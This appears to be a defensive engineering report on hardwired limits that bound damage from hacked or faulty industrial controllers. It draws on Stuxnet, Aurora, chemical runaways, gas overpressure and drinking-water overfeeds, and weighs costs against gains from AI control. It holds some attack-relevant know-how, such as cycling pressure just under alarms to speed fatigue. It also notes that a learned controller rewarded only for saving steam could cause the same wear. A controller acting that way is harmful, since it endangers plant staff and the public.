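The Stuxnet malware, which security researchers identified in 2010, damaged gas centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Each centrifuge has a tall, thin rotor that normally turns about 1,064 times a second. Stuxnet took over the drives that set the motors' speed. Every few weeks it raised the speed to 1,410 turns a second for a few minutes, or let it fall to about 2, and then returned it to normal. It also hid its changes from the engineers' programming software. Outside analysts estimated that Iran replaced roughly 1,000 centrifuges around that time, though some may have broken for other reasons.

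A fixed speed limit of 1,100 turns a second would have blocked the fast phase, in which the force pulling the rotor apart rose by about 76%, but not the slow phase. A long rotor vibrates violently at several resonant speeds below its working speed. It has to pass through them whenever it starts or stops, so a trip that blocked those speeds would also prevent the plant from starting.

Wightman's hypothetical attack, which holds a motor at its resonant speed, poses the same problem. For a slightly unbalanced rotor, the size of the vibration, as a multiple of the imbalance, is

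*r*² ÷ √((1 − *r*²)² + (2*ζr*)²)

where *r* is the speed divided by the resonant speed and *ζ* measures the damping. With *ζ* = 0.02, the vibration is 25 times the imbalance at the resonant speed, but only about 1.8 times at 20% below it and 3.3 times at 20% above. An overspeed trip is useless here because going faster is safer. A switch that responds to vibration is better, and mechanical ones exist, in which a jolt throws a metal arm off a magnet and cuts the motor's power. Its setting still has to allow for the shaking of a normal start, so weaker vibration can wear out the bearings without tripping it.

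In the Aurora test of 2007, Idaho National Laboratory's engineers destroyed a 2.25-megawatt diesel generator by opening and closing its circuit breaker. The voltages of a generator and of the grid both rise and fall many times a second, and they have to do so in step when the breaker closes. The engineers opened the breaker, let the generator drift out of step and closed it again. If the generator runs *d* cycles a second faster than the grid, then after *t* seconds it is 360 × *d* × *t* degrees ahead. The voltage across the open breaker is then

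2 × normal voltage × sin(angle ÷ 2)

If the generator and the grid differ by one cycle a second, the voltage across the open breaker reaches 1.4 times normal after a quarter of a second and twice normal after half a second. Closing the breaker then drives a huge current through the generator and violently twists its shaft. After several such closings, the generator was smoking and wrecked. The voltage on each side of the breaker could stay normal and the frequency nearly normal throughout, because the damage came from closing the breaker when the two sides were out of step.

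A fixed relay can limit this hazard if it compares the generator's voltage with the grid's and blocks the breaker's closing circuit until they are in step. But an attacker may be able to disconnect and reconnect the generator, along with the surrounding part of the grid, by using a breaker further out that the relay does not block.

### Reactions that outrun the relief system

T2 Laboratories, a company of 12 people in Jacksonville, Florida, made a petrol additive in a 2,450-gallon reactor. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, or CSB (2009), investigated the explosion that destroyed the plant on 19 December 2007. In the first step, molten sodium reacted with the other ingredients and gave off heat and hydrogen. Operators turned off the heating at 300°F, and the heat of the reaction kept raising the temperature. At 360°F they started cooling the reactor by injecting city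 water into a jacket around it and letting the water boil away.

In laboratory tests, CSB found a second, unwanted reaction that began above 390°F. Only cooling kept the batch out of that range, and the cooling system had one water supply valve and no backup that an operator could turn on quickly. At 1:23 that afternoon, the control room reported a cooling problem. By 1:33 the reactor had burst with the energy of about 1,400 pounds of TNT, killing four people and injuring 32.

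The reactor had a rupture disc on a 4-inch pipe. Employees said it was set at 400 psi, well under the vessel's 600 psi rating. According to ISHN, a safety magazine, the disc burst, but too late to relieve the pressure. CSB found the relief device too small for a runaway reaction, according to H2tools, a hydrogen safety website.

A runaway accelerates because heat production rises faster with temperature than cooling does. As a rule of thumb, a reaction's speed doubles with every 18°F rise, while the heat that a cooling jacket removes grows only in proportion to the temperature difference between the reactor and the jacket. Suppose cooling just balances the reaction at 360°F, with water boiling in the jacket at 212°F. At 396°F the reaction makes four times as much heat, but the jacket removes only 1.24 times as much (184 ÷ 148). T2 had also increased its batches by a third in 2005, which meant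 a third more heat and gas for the same vent.

A more recent case shows that a working relief system may delay a rupture by only minutes. CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) describes an explosion in November 2024 at a caramel colouring factory in Louisville, Kentucky. At 2:39 p.m., the valve that normally vented gas from one reactor closed, although the controller was signalling it to open. The sugar inside got hotter and broke down into carbon dioxide and other products. At 2:54 the rupture disc and relief valve opened as designed, and the pressure fell briefly. At 2:57 the vessel burst. It was built for 75 psi, and the last recorded pressure was 237 psi. The explosion killed two people.

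CSB's modelling found that the relief valve needed an opening of 16.74 square inches, four times the 4.186 it had. The plant could also have removed the valve and relied on the 4-inch disc beneath it, because the valve, which is there to close again after a release, restricted the flow.

The CSB could not establish why the vent valve shut. A bad command could have the same effect, so the accident is relevant to any controller that can close such a valve, whether it has been hacked or uses machine learning. The steam heating stayed on for about eight minutes after the vent closed because the batch had not yet reached its target temperature.

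A stronger vessel would have been no easy way out. In a closed laboratory test the same mixture reached 1,509 psi, twenty times the reactor's rating. Limiting the material that has yet to react is more promising. If cooling stops, the batch can get no hotter than

temperature now + heat left in the unreacted material ÷ heat needed to warm the batch by one degree

T2's operators loaded all the sodium at the start. Where the chemistry allows gradual feeding, a plant could keep so little unreacted material in the vessel that its reaction could warm the batch by only 20°F. A batch that lost its cooling at 360°F would stop at 380°F, too cool to start the second reaction. A small feed pump limits the feed rate, but the plant also needs an interlock that stops the feed if the reaction stalls, or unreacted material will build up.

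Relief devices and interlocks do not protect against a reaction that nobody has tested for. T2's owners had seen unexpected heating in at least three early batches. The Louisville factory had tested a different recipe in 2012 and fitted larger relief valves to two other reactors. When it installed the reactor that later exploded, it copied the old, smaller valve size from a third reactor.

### When the vent does the harm

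A relief device protects a vessel by letting its contents out. At BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005, that release set off an accident that killed 15 people and injured 180. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (CSB, 2007) reports that a distillation tower filled with too much liquid during a start-up. Three relief valves opened, as they should have, and sent the liquid to a blowdown drum, a vessel for collecting such releases. The drum, which had a stack open to the air, quickly overfilled, and flammable liquid shot out of the top and exploded. All 15 deaths occurred in or near trailers, some as close as 121 feet from the drum.

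The CSB found that a flare would have prevented the BP refinery accident or made it much less severe, but cost had discouraged the refinery from installing one (Oil & Gas Journal, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*). EHS Today explains that a proper flare system needs a vessel large enough to hold the liquid as well as a flame to burn the vapour. The size of that vessel limits the harm. Suppose relief valves pass 100 cubic metres of liquid an hour into a drum with 25 cubic metres of free space. The drum overflows after 15 minutes unless someone stops the feed, and an attacker at the controls can keep the feed running. If the tank that supplies the tower holds only 20 cubic metres, the drum can't overflow from that source, whatever commands anyone sends.

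The problem appeared again after Texas City, in a 2018 accident in Pasadena, Texas. CSB's *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022) lists the design of the relief system's discharge first among the accident's safety issues.

When a vessel holds toxic material, releasing it through a relief valve can be worse than the rupture the valve prevents. The gas that killed thousands of people at Bhopal, India, in 1984 escaped from its storage tank through a relief valve. If a gas is toxic, an attacker may only need to raise the pressure until the valve opens. Instrumented shut-off has an advantage over relief in these cases because it keeps the material inside.

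A plant can store less of the toxic material, or build the vessel to hold the highest pressure the process can reach. It can also send the release to a catch tank of cold liquid that absorbs it, or to a scrubber, which washes the gas. A scrubber usually depends on a pump, which may be on the same control system as the rest of the plant. Distance is the remaining protection against whatever still escapes, and the people in the Texas City trailers were very close to the release.

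### Two regulators on a dead pipe

On 13 September 2018, gas at far too high a pressure reached homes in three towns in the Merrimack Valley, Massachusetts, and caused fires and explosions. One person died, 22 went to hospital, and 131 buildings were damaged. The main account is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019).

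The system took gas at about 75 psi and delivered it to homes at about 0.5 psi. At each of its 14 supply stations, the gas passed through two regulators in series, one to control the pressure and the other as a backup. Each had a sensing line, a thin tube that carried the pressure in the street main back to the regulator. If that pressure fell, the regulator opened further.

Columbia Gas was replacing an old cast iron main with a plastic one. The sensing lines of both regulators at the Winthrop Avenue station were still attached to the old pipe. Shortly before four o'clock, a crew about half a mile away disconnected the old main. Its pressure fell, so both regulators opened. Nothing could raise the pressure in the disconnected pipe, so they kept opening until they were fully open. The gas went into the new main and on to the houses.

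The control centre in Ohio received its first high-pressure alarm at 4:04. Staff there could monitor the pressures but not control them, so they had to telephone for a technician. At 4:30 a technician at the station heard the rush of gas and shut off the flow. At 5:19 another employee still measured 2.5 psi in a house, five times the normal pressure.

No attacker could have reprogrammed these regulators over a network, so they would pass the three-part test for a non-programmable device. They still failed, for the same reason as the steam vessel's layers behind the plugged tube. The backup protected against a broken regulator, but both regulators relied on the same wrong reading and made the pressure worse.

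The station met the federal rules, which required that no single incident "such as an explosion in a vault or damage by a vehicle" disable both regulators. The danger was already known. In 1977 a gas company in El Paso, Texas, isolated a section of main that contained the sensing lines, and the regulators overpressured more than 750 service lines. In 2015 Columbia Gas's parent company warned its staff that an isolated sensing line could cause a catastrophe, but its precautions covered only digging within 25 feet of a station, and the crew was more than 2,000 feet away. Several people on the project knew that the sensing lines had to be moved, but NTSB found no evidence that anyone wrote a work order for this.

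A relief valve on the new main would have responded to the pressure that reached the houses, but it would have had to vent all the gas the open station could supply into the street. Columbia Gas instead rebuilt the system with high-pressure mains and a regulator at every meter. Each regulator has its own overpressure protection, and one that fails should affect only one customer. The NTSB also asked the federal pipeline safety agency to make sure low-pressure gas systems are protected against a single operator error or equipment failure.

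### When stopping is the accident

Fail-safe design relies on a stopped plant being safe, which is true of a steam vessel. But stopping a power grid, a hospital's oxygen supply, a reactor's cooling or a turbine's oil pumps causes harm, and an attacker may find it easier to trigger the protection on such equipment than to defeat it.

Freeman and colleagues give several examples from electricity. Attackers could target the overcurrent protection on transmission lines, which disconnects a line when it carries too much current. They could also use the control centre's system to cut off customers, or show an operator false data so that the operator cuts them off. Disconnecting the lines near a power station also keeps its output from reaching customers. Suppose a grid keeps 1,000 megawatts in reserve to cover the loss of its largest generator. If an attacker trips three 600-megawatt units at once,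 the grid is 800 megawatts short and has to disconnect customers, even though no generator is damaged.

American nuclear plants long ago limited the protective trips on their emergency diesel generators, which power the cooling pumps when the grid fails, because stopping these engines in an emergency is dangerous. During normal running and tests, many trips can stop the engine. NRC's *Issue 110* explains that once an emergency signal starts the engine, typically only the trips for low oil pressure, overspeed, and electrical faults inside the generator remain active. As many as nine others, including the one for hot cooling water, then only sound an alarm. Plants accept the risk of ruining an engine to avoid losing cooling because of a false reading.

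NRC asked whether it would be safer to leave every trip active, since an engine with a genuine fault might destroy itself. Analysts estimated the chance of core damage after an emergency signal, using a simplified plant with two diesel generators:

| Assumption | Chance of core damage per emergency signal |
|---|---|
| Present practice, most trips bypassed | 1.4 in 10,000 |
| All trips active, equipment stops twice as often | 1.9 in 10,000 |
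| All trips active, equipment stops five times as often | 3.4 in 10,000 |

The analysts chose the factors of two and five only to show the direction of the effect and believed the true increase would be much smaller. But most trips on this equipment were spurious or unnecessary, and the NRC dropped the proposal.

The 1992 study does not consider attackers. It assumes that operators can recover from nearly all of the added trips within minutes. Someone who can set off a trip again after each restart would break that assumption, which strengthens the case for bypassing. But if a false emergency signal can switch off nine trips, an attacker could use it to remove protection from a healthy engine and then suppress the alarms. The trips that remain should therefore be ones that software cannot command.

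When an attack stops something a process needs, such as cooling, spare capacity limits the harm better than any trip. The owner of a cooled reactor could put a water tank above the vessel, with a valve that opens when power is lost. Water then flows by gravity until the tank is empty, with no pump for anyone to stop. Separate backup equipment that staff can start by hand also helps, provided nothing on the control network can stop it. These measures do not limit how long the outage lasts. If the tank lasts two hours, the staff have two hours to disconnect the attacker or find more water.

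### Slow damage and bad product

Metal can crack under loads that it could easily bear once. In July 2010 an Enbridge oil pipeline burst at Marshall, Michigan, and spilled more than 840,000 gallons. NTSB traced the rupture to fatigue cracks that had grown from defects under the pipe's coating. Fatigue is the growth of cracks under repeated loading, and no single load has to be excessive. (Enbridge's staff, unaware of the break, continued to pump oil into the pipe for 17 hours.)

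An attacker could speed up fatigue without setting off any protection. In steel, a crack's growth per cycle is roughly proportional to the cube of the pressure swing. Suppose the pressure in the steam vessel normally swings by 1 bar once a day, and the vessel would last 1,000 years at that rate. If an attacker made the controller swing the pressure between 3 and 6.9 bar every hour, always below the 7 bar alarm, each swing would do about 59 times (3.9³) as much damage, and there would be 24 times as many swings. The vessel would then last about eight months. A learned controller might do something similar without an attacker if its training rewarded saving steam and didn't account for wear.

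A small orifice plate in the steam line limits the damage from repeated pressure swings by slowing every pressure rise. If the plate allowed only one full swing a day, the swings would take about 17 years to use up the vessel's life, which would give inspectors time to find the cracks. The plate does not reduce damage from corrosion or from heating and cooling.

Some accidents make the product dangerous without damaging the equipment. A steriliser that runs too cool does not overpressurise its vessel, so the relief valve stays closed, but the medicine inside may carry live bacteria. Fixed equipment can sometimes limit an excess, as when a dosing pump is too small to poison a water supply, but it helps much less when there is too little of something, such as heat or disinfectant.

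Independent laboratory tests can catch bad product before anyone uses it, if the laboratory's instruments and records are separate from the plant's control system. But if 1% of the vials in a large batch are contaminated, a test of 20 vials misses the problem 82% of the time (0.99²⁰), and catching it 95% of the time takes about 300 vials. Standalone temperature recorders placed among the vials give better evidence, because they show whether the whole load got hot enough. A drug maker can hold a batch back until it has the results, but a waterworks can hold back only as much water as its tanks contain. Neither will find a contaminant that nobody thought to test for.

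### Questions to ask about a hazard

These questions help to decide whether a fixed device can bound a particular hazard:

1. Is there one physical quantity that shows when harm is about to start? If the harm depends on timing or repetition, look for a quantity closer to the damage, such as vibration in place of speed.
2. With every valve and heater at its worst setting, how long does the plant take to get from the device's trip point to disaster, and can the device do enough in that time?
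3. Where does the released material go, and can that place hold all of it?
4. Does the device respond to conditions at the equipment it protects? If its reading comes through a tube or wire, what does the device do when that reading drops to zero?
5. What happens if the device acts when nothing is wrong, and then does so again after every restart?
6. Could a controller cause the harm while staying inside every limit?
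7. If the device fails, how much material or energy is there to do damage?

Ammonia is a toxic gas that can be stored as a liquid under pressure. Pressure is the right quantity for a relief valve to act on, and on a warm day it rises slowly enough for the valve to cope. The valve is in direct contact with the ammonia, so it needs no separate pressure reading. However, when it opens, it releases ammonia into the air. A tank built for 20 bar can stay shut up to about 50°C, which removes most reasons for the valve to open, but a fire could still heat the tank enough to open it. A site that stores one tonne of ammonia instead of fifty cannot release more than one tonne, whatever its software does.

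## How can limits on dosing equipment protect drinking water?

Waterworks add small amounts of strong chemicals to water that people drink. One is sodium hydroxide, or lye, which makes acidic water less corrosive but can burn the mouth and throat if there is too much of it. On 5 February 2021, the sodium hydroxide setpoint at a plant in Oldsmar, Florida, jumped from 100 parts per million to 11,100. (In water, one part per million is about one milligram per litre.)

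Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) says that an operator saw the cursor move on the screen at 8 a.m. but was not concerned, because supervisors often logged in remotely. At 1:30 p.m. the operator watched the cursor raise the setpoint and immediately changed it back. Officials estimated that the change would have taken 24 to 36 hours to affect the drinking water, which the plant supplies to about 15,000 people. The screen accepted such a wide range of values because the plant treats brackish groundwater, which needs varying amounts of sodium hydroxide.

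Investigators have never established that there was an intruder. *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility*, an advisory from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, attributes the change to "unidentified cyber actors" but adds that the FBI could not confirm a targeted intrusion. In Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023), former city manager Al Braithwaite called it a "non-event" that an employee had caused by mistake. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reports that WaterISAC, an industry group, had suggested early on that someone meant to enter 110 or 111 and left the old zeros in place. The sheriff's office told CyberScoop that the case was still open.

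The engineering question is how much sodium hydroxide the plant could have delivered, whether the setting came from an intruder or a typing mistake. ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021) gives the plant's capacity as 2 million gallons a day, or about 7,600 cubic metres. At that flow, a dose of 11,100 parts per million would take 84 tonnes of sodium hydroxide a day. If the plant used the common 50% solution, its pump would have had to deliver about 4,600 litres an hour, compared with 41 litres an hour for the normal dose. A pump that could deliver only 82 litres an hour would have limited the dose at that flow to 200 parts per million, even if the screen showed 11,100.

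### Overfeeds that reached customers

Fluoride accidents show that dosing equipment can sicken and kill people when nobody notices an overfeed in time. In May 1992 an overfeed at Hooper Bay, a Yup'ik village in Alaska, made an estimated 296 people ill and killed one, according to the Indian Health Service, the federal agency that provides health care to Native Americans. *The Safety of Fluoride Compounds and Their Effect on the Human Body* reports that the water contained 150 parts per million of fluoride, compared with a usual target of about 1. The Anchorage Daily News (1992) reported that the fluoride went into a holding tank by accident, that the village had no certified water operator, and that it had not sent the state any monitoring results for nearly two years.

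A year later, a Mississippi town of 2,600 people had a fluoride overfeed while its dosing pump was off. Penman, Brackin and Embrey, in *Outbreak of Acute Fluoride Poisoning Caused by a Fluoride Overfeed, Mississippi, 1993*, traced it to a missing spring in a valve that should have stopped liquid from siphoning through the idle pump, and to a dosing line that ended below the level of the fluoride tank. Over 12 days, about 80 pounds of sodium fluoride drained into a reservoir holding 20,000 gallons of water.

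City workers then pumped some of that reservoir's water into the mains instead of dumping it. Of the 62 people who went to a local restaurant that day, 34 fell ill, most within minutes of starting to drink. Penman and colleagues calculated that the reservoir could have held 216 milligrams of fluoride per litre, and tap water from a nearby house contained 200. The town's other plant was missing the same spring, but its dosing line ended above the liquid level in the tank, and siphoning began only when the investigators lowered the line.

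### The largest dose a pump can deliver

CISA recommends equipment that physically prevents dangerous conditions even if attackers control the plant, such as a small chemical pump or a small chemical tank. It suggests that attackers who took over a sodium hydroxide pump would then be unable to raise the pH to dangerous levels. That depends on the numbers. The highest concentration a pump can produce is

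largest dose (mg/L) = pump capacity (L/h) × solution strength (g/L) ÷ water flow (m³/h)

A plant that treats 10,000 cubic metres of water a day and needs 10 mg/L of sodium hydroxide uses 100 kilograms of it a day. A 50% solution contains about 760 grams per litre, so the pump has to deliver about 5.5 litres an hour.

A 110-litre pump, twenty times the size needed, could deliver 200 mg/L. If the first 10 mg/L neutralised the water's acidity and nothing absorbed the rest, the water would reach a pH of about 11.7, which is caustic enough to irritate eyes and skin. Most water contains bicarbonate, which absorbs some of the excess. An 11-litre pump, twice the size needed, could deliver at most 20 mg/L at full flow.

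The largest dose rises as the flow falls, because the same chemical goes into less water:

| Pump capacity | Full flow | Half flow | Quarter flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times the need | 14 mg/L | 29 mg/L | 57 mg/L |
| Twice the need | 20 mg/L | 40 mg/L | 80 mg/L |
| 3.3 times the need | 33 mg/L | 67 mg/L | 133 mg/L |
| 20 times the need | 200 mg/L | 400 mg/L | 800 mg/L |

The factors of 1.4 and 3.3 come from *Engineering and Administrative Recommendations for Water Fluoridation, 1995*, which CDC, the US public health agency, issued after Hooper Bay. It recommends that dosing pumps always run at between 30 and 70% of their capacity. The range is meant to keep dosing accurate, but it also limits the size of an overdose. CDC warns that an oversized pump can cause serious overfeeds if someone sets it too high.

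The same arithmetic applies to Hooper Bay. A pump with twice the capacity needed for 1 mg/L of fluoride can't produce 150 mg/L unless the water flow falls to about 1/75 of normal. Either the pump was far too large, or it kept running with hardly any fresh water entering the tank, or something other than the pump delivered the fluoride.

### Limits for when the flow drops

If the water stops flowing but the 11-litre pump keeps running, the pump adds more than 8 kilograms of sodium hydroxide in an hour. In 10 cubic metres of standing water, that averages about 840 mg/L, and the concentration is much higher near the injection point.

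A hardwired flow interlock keeps the dosing pump from running when no water is flowing. CDC wants the dosing pump wired in series with the well pump, so that it has power only when the well pump does. CDC also wants the dosing pump to be physically impossible to plug into a live outlet, for example because its plug fits only the interlocked socket. But an attacker could run the well pump against a closed valve, so that it has power while no water moves. A flow switch in the same circuit would stop the dosing pump in that case, and CDC recommends a flow or pressure switch as a backup for systems serving fewer than 500 people.

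The switch's setting determines the highest possible dose. With the 11-litre pump, a switch that cuts the power below half flow limits the dose to 40 mg/L, but the plant then can't treat water at night if demand falls below that level. Running the well pump at a steady rate into a storage tank avoids this problem, because the tank absorbs changes in demand. The alternative is a dosing pump that adjusts its speed to a flow meter's reading, but if an attacker can falsify that reading, the pump can still run at full speed while the flow is low.

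CDC suggests that a system with an operator present around the clock may not need the interlock. That makes sense for a broken pump, but less so for an attack, because the attacker may have falsified the operator's display.

A small day tank limits how much chemical can enter the water. The 10,000-cubic-metre plant uses about 130 litres of solution a day, so a one-day tank holds 100 kilograms of chemical. If all of it went into a 5,000-cubic-metre reservoir and mixed, the concentration would rise by 20 mg/L. A tank holding a month's supply could raise it by 600 mg/L. The day tank keeps the rise to 20 mg/L only if the water mixes before it reaches anyone. The pump that is twenty times too large would empty the day tank in little more than an hour, sending out a slug of water at 200 mg/L.

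The tank limits the dose only if software cannot refill it. CDC recommends that school water systems add water to the fluoride tank by hand, partly because this limits the amount of solution available. In Mississippi, about 900 litres of solution had to leave the tank to carry that much fluoride. With a 100-litre tank refilled by hand, one filling could not have raised the reservoir's fluoride level above about 24 mg/L. That is still more than twice the level at which CDC tells operators to shut off the equipment immediately.

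Diluting the sodium hydroxide does not reduce the possible overdose if the plant installs a larger pump to compensate. A 5% solution contains about a fourteenth as much sodium hydroxide per litre as a 50% solution, so the plant would need a pump fourteen times larger to deliver its normal 10 mg/L, and the margin for an overdose would be the same as before. Dilution is useful when the smallest available pump is too big for the stronger solution. However, if a supplier fills the weak solution's tank with 50% solution by mistake, every dose will be fourteen times too strong. CDC tells plants never to dilute fluorosilicic acid, a fluoride chemical, because of the danger to the operator, and notes that small enough pumps exist for plants of any size.

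An independent pH switch measures the dosed water directly. A probe downstream of the injection point feeds a fixed analog circuit, and a relay cuts the dosing pump's power if the pH goes above, say, 9.5. The switch works at any flow and doesn't depend on the pump's size or the solution's strength. However, pH probes foul and drift, so someone has to clean and calibrate them regularly. Many of the instruments that read them are small computers with adjustable settings, so they fail the three-part test for non-programmable devices. Cutting the pump's power also doesn't stop the solution from siphoning into the water.

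### Ways around the pump's limit

A siphon moves liquid without the pump, so the pump's capacity doesn't limit the flow. CDC requires two spring-loaded antisiphon valves, one at the pump and one at the injection point. It calls for staff to take both apart at least once a year and test them under vacuum every six months. It also advises against placing the pump below the liquid level in the tank. The Mississippi plants had lost their valve springs without anyone noticing, a hidden failure like a relief valve that has stuck shut. Ending the dosing line above the tank's highest liquid level protects against a siphon without any moving parts, provided the line stays in place.

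A spare pump can double the maximum dose if software can run both pumps at once. Idaho's rules, as reproduced on the legal website Justia, call for at least two feeders where a chemical is essential to protecting the supply, with automatic switchover when necessary. Running together, the two 11-litre pumps can deliver 40 mg/L at full flow and 160 mg/L at quarter flow. The plant can keep the spare without raising the maximum dose by powering both pumps through one changeover switch that physically cannot connect them at the same time. A relay can operate the switch if the first pump fails.

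A pump's current setting may also be much lower than its capacity. Many dosing pumps push a diaphragm back and forth, and their output is the volume of each stroke times the number of strokes per minute. Suppose a pump can deliver 44 litres an hour, and staff have turned the knob that sets its stroke volume down to 25%. If the knob can only be turned by hand, software can raise the pump's speed but can't make it deliver more than 11 litres an hour. If a small motor turns the knob, or the pump accepts its stroke setting over a network, the calculation should use 44 litres an hour.

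Local controls can also cause an overfeed. Dosing pumps have a priming switch for filling the line, and CDC wants it spring-loaded so that nobody can leave it on. Human error and maintenance faults together caused a later fluoride overfeed that affected 50 homes in Sandy, Utah, according to DrBicuspid's *Second Opinion*.

### What the standards ask for

The best-known American design guide is the Ten States Standards, from a board of officials representing ten states and Ontario. The Minnesota Department of Health's *10 States Standards* dates the current edition to 2022. Many other states use the standards in their own design requirements, according to the Great Lakes-Upper Mississippi River Board's *10 States Standards*.

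State dosing rules include some of the protections described here. The Illinois General Assembly's *Title 35* requires automatically operated plants to wire each chemical feeder to the well or service pump so that one can't run without the other. Utah requires similar wiring and an antisiphon device for fluoride, and tells designers to consider overfeeds when sizing the pump, according to rules on Justia.

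Other rules favor larger equipment because a shortage of chemical is also dangerous. Justia's *New Jersey Administrative Code* requires a day tank to hold at least eight hours' worth of solution. Another Utah rule, also on Justia, requires enough standby capacity to replace the largest feeder. Neither requirement rules out a limit on the dose, but a designer who thinks only about shortages will tend to choose a bigger pump and tank. CDC's fluoride recommendations address both shortage and overdose by calling for at least a three-month supply in storage but only a one- or two-day supply of acid in the day tank.

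Idaho has started to use grants to encourage such limits. *Securing Water Systems Against Cyber-Threats* (2025), a Water Online article by Idaho National Laboratory, reports that the state's environmental department now scores grant applications higher if they include cyber-informed engineering. Idaho has hundreds of community water systems, most serving 3,300 people or fewer, and the department is trying to reach the consultants who design them. When it invited letters of interest in late 2024, 45% of respondents said they would include the approach. Those are only stated intentions, and stronger evidence would be a count of plants that have fitted smaller pumps or hardwired interlocks.

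### What the limits cost

A tight limit can leave a plant unable to dose enough chemical when demand rises. Suppose a hot summer raises the plant's flow by half, and a change in the raw water raises the required dose from 10 to 18 mg/L. The plant then needs about 15 litres of solution an hour, but the 11-litre-an-hour pump can supply only about 13 mg/L.

The plant could size its pump for the worst summer on record, but then the pump could overdose the water by more on every other day. It could instead keep a second pump that staff have to connect by hand. Someone then has to drive to the site, which may take hours at an unstaffed plant, and remember to disconnect the pump afterwards. Oldsmar's variable groundwater is a harder case, because a fixed limit has to allow for the highest dose the water ever needs.

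Small day tanks take labour to refill. If refilling one takes half an hour a day, that adds up to about 180 hours a year, a lot for a utility with one operator. A two-day tank halves the number of refills but doubles the amount an attacker could release. Refilling also exposes staff to a chemical that can burn them, so the plant needs protective clothing and an emergency shower.

The equipment need not cost much if the utility makes the change when a pump is due for replacement. Andrew Ohrt of the consultancy West Yost told the laboratory that about 80% of the necessary changes are relatively straightforward, and that smaller utilities have an easier job than large ones. His firm sells this kind of work, but he is probably right about pump sizes. A small utility may still have no one to do the calculation or test the interlock every year. Hooper Bay had no certified operator, and a village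 like that has the most to gain from a pump that can't deliver a lethal dose.

### Too little chemical

A limit on dosing capacity doesn't help if someone stops the chemical. Chlorine kills germs, and an attacker who stops the chlorine pump may harm more people than one who speeds it up. CDC (1993) counted 34 drinking water outbreaks in the United States in 1991 and 1992, which made an estimated 17,464 people ill, and only two were chemical poisonings. CDC found that disinfection was not always in place or used reliably, though investigators never identified the cause of 23 of the outbreaks, and some of the others involved germs that resist chlorine. The Anchorage Daily News reported that village operators sometimes turned off treatment chemicals because residents disliked the taste. The overdose at Hooper Bay also led many tribal water systems to stop adding fluoride.

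Fixed equipment can set a minimum dose as well as a maximum if the flow is steady. Suppose a plant needs 2 mg/L of chlorine. A fixed-speed pump wired directly to the well pump could supply 1.5 mg/L, and a second pump under the control system could add up to 1 mg/L more. The dose would stay between 1.5 and 2.5 mg/L whatever the controller commanded, as long as the tank had chlorine and the line was clear.

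An independent chlorine analyser could cover those cases by stopping the pump that sends water to customers when the chlorine falls too low. Stored water would supply the town for a while, but if it ran out, firefighters would have no water, and the loss of pressure could let dirty groundwater into leaking pipes. The analyser should therefore sound an alarm that does not pass through the control system, and staff need a way to dose the water by hand before the tanks are empty.

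## What does hardwired protection cost a plant that wants gains from AI control?

A waterworks gives up little by fitting a dosing pump that can deliver at most twice the normal dose, because it rarely needs more. Fixed limits can cost more at a plant that uses a learned controller to raise profit, since a process is often most profitable when run close to its limits. The cost depends on how much the controller actually adds to profit and how much the fixed limits reduce that gain.

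### Gains in working plants

One of the longest records of AI control comes from ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber. A tower at its Yokkaichi plant purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber, by distillation. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. ENEOS and Yokogawa, a supplier of control systems, trained a controller to do this by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and training favours those that score well. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, describes a six-month trial in which operators reviewed the controller's suggestions and entered the acceptable ones by hand. Engineers let the controller move the valves only after that trial.

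In early 2022 the controller ran the tower for 35 days without a manual takeover or any substandard product. It then ran for about a year, through temperature changes of about 40°C. Yokogawa (2023) reported 40% less steam than under manual control, but according to a footnote, the baseline is only the steam that operators had used to maintain the liquid level. The saving for the whole tower may be smaller, and the two companies did the measuring themselves. In 2026 Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, said the controller had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

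How much upkeep the controller needs is less clear. Yokogawa said in 2023 that the same model stayed in use after the plant made modifications during a maintenance shutdown. Its *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a new, more stable version that went into use after a shutdown in April 2022. These may be different shutdowns.

Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) describes a larger installation at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several learned controllers directly run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas with a solvent called amine. In initial results, the unit used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity. The companies gave no baseline or test period and were still evaluating the system.

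The best-known claim of savings from AI control came in 2016, when Google reported that a neural network's recommendations had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted the claim because it was not peer reviewed or reproducible. It also cites a better documented 17.9% cut in Google's cooling costs, but that came from predictive control, which calculates each move from a model of the plant. In another study of a working data centre, reinforcement learning saved 14 to 21% of energy.

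*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) relies on live tests in two commercial buildings, where a learned controller chose setpoints and switched equipment on and off. The buildings used 9% and 13% less cooling energy than they did under controllers from Trane Technologies, the building-management company that took part. The survey does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning.

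Refineries also use neural networks to move setpoints. The refining magazine PTQ (2025) reported that results on one distillation column at the Big West refinery had depended on which operator was on duty. The software company Imubit helped build an optimiser that adjusts the heat going into the column and the temperature of the liquid returning to it. PTQ's *Catalysis 2026* (2026) includes a vendor's account of similar systems that send new setpoints every few minutes.

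Gains in simulation do not always carry over to real equipment. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, examine a trial in which a learned controller ran the heating network of a research factory in Germany, switching gas engines, a boiler and a heat store on and off and choosing their setpoints. In a 90-day simulation, its operating costs were 18% lower than those of the factory's rule-based controller. In three days on the real equipment, they were about 4% higher, and the supply temperature missed its target by 3.5 degrees, compared with 1.1 under the rule-based controller. Three days is a short test, and the two controllers started from different conditions, but a company should not budget for savings shown only in simulation.

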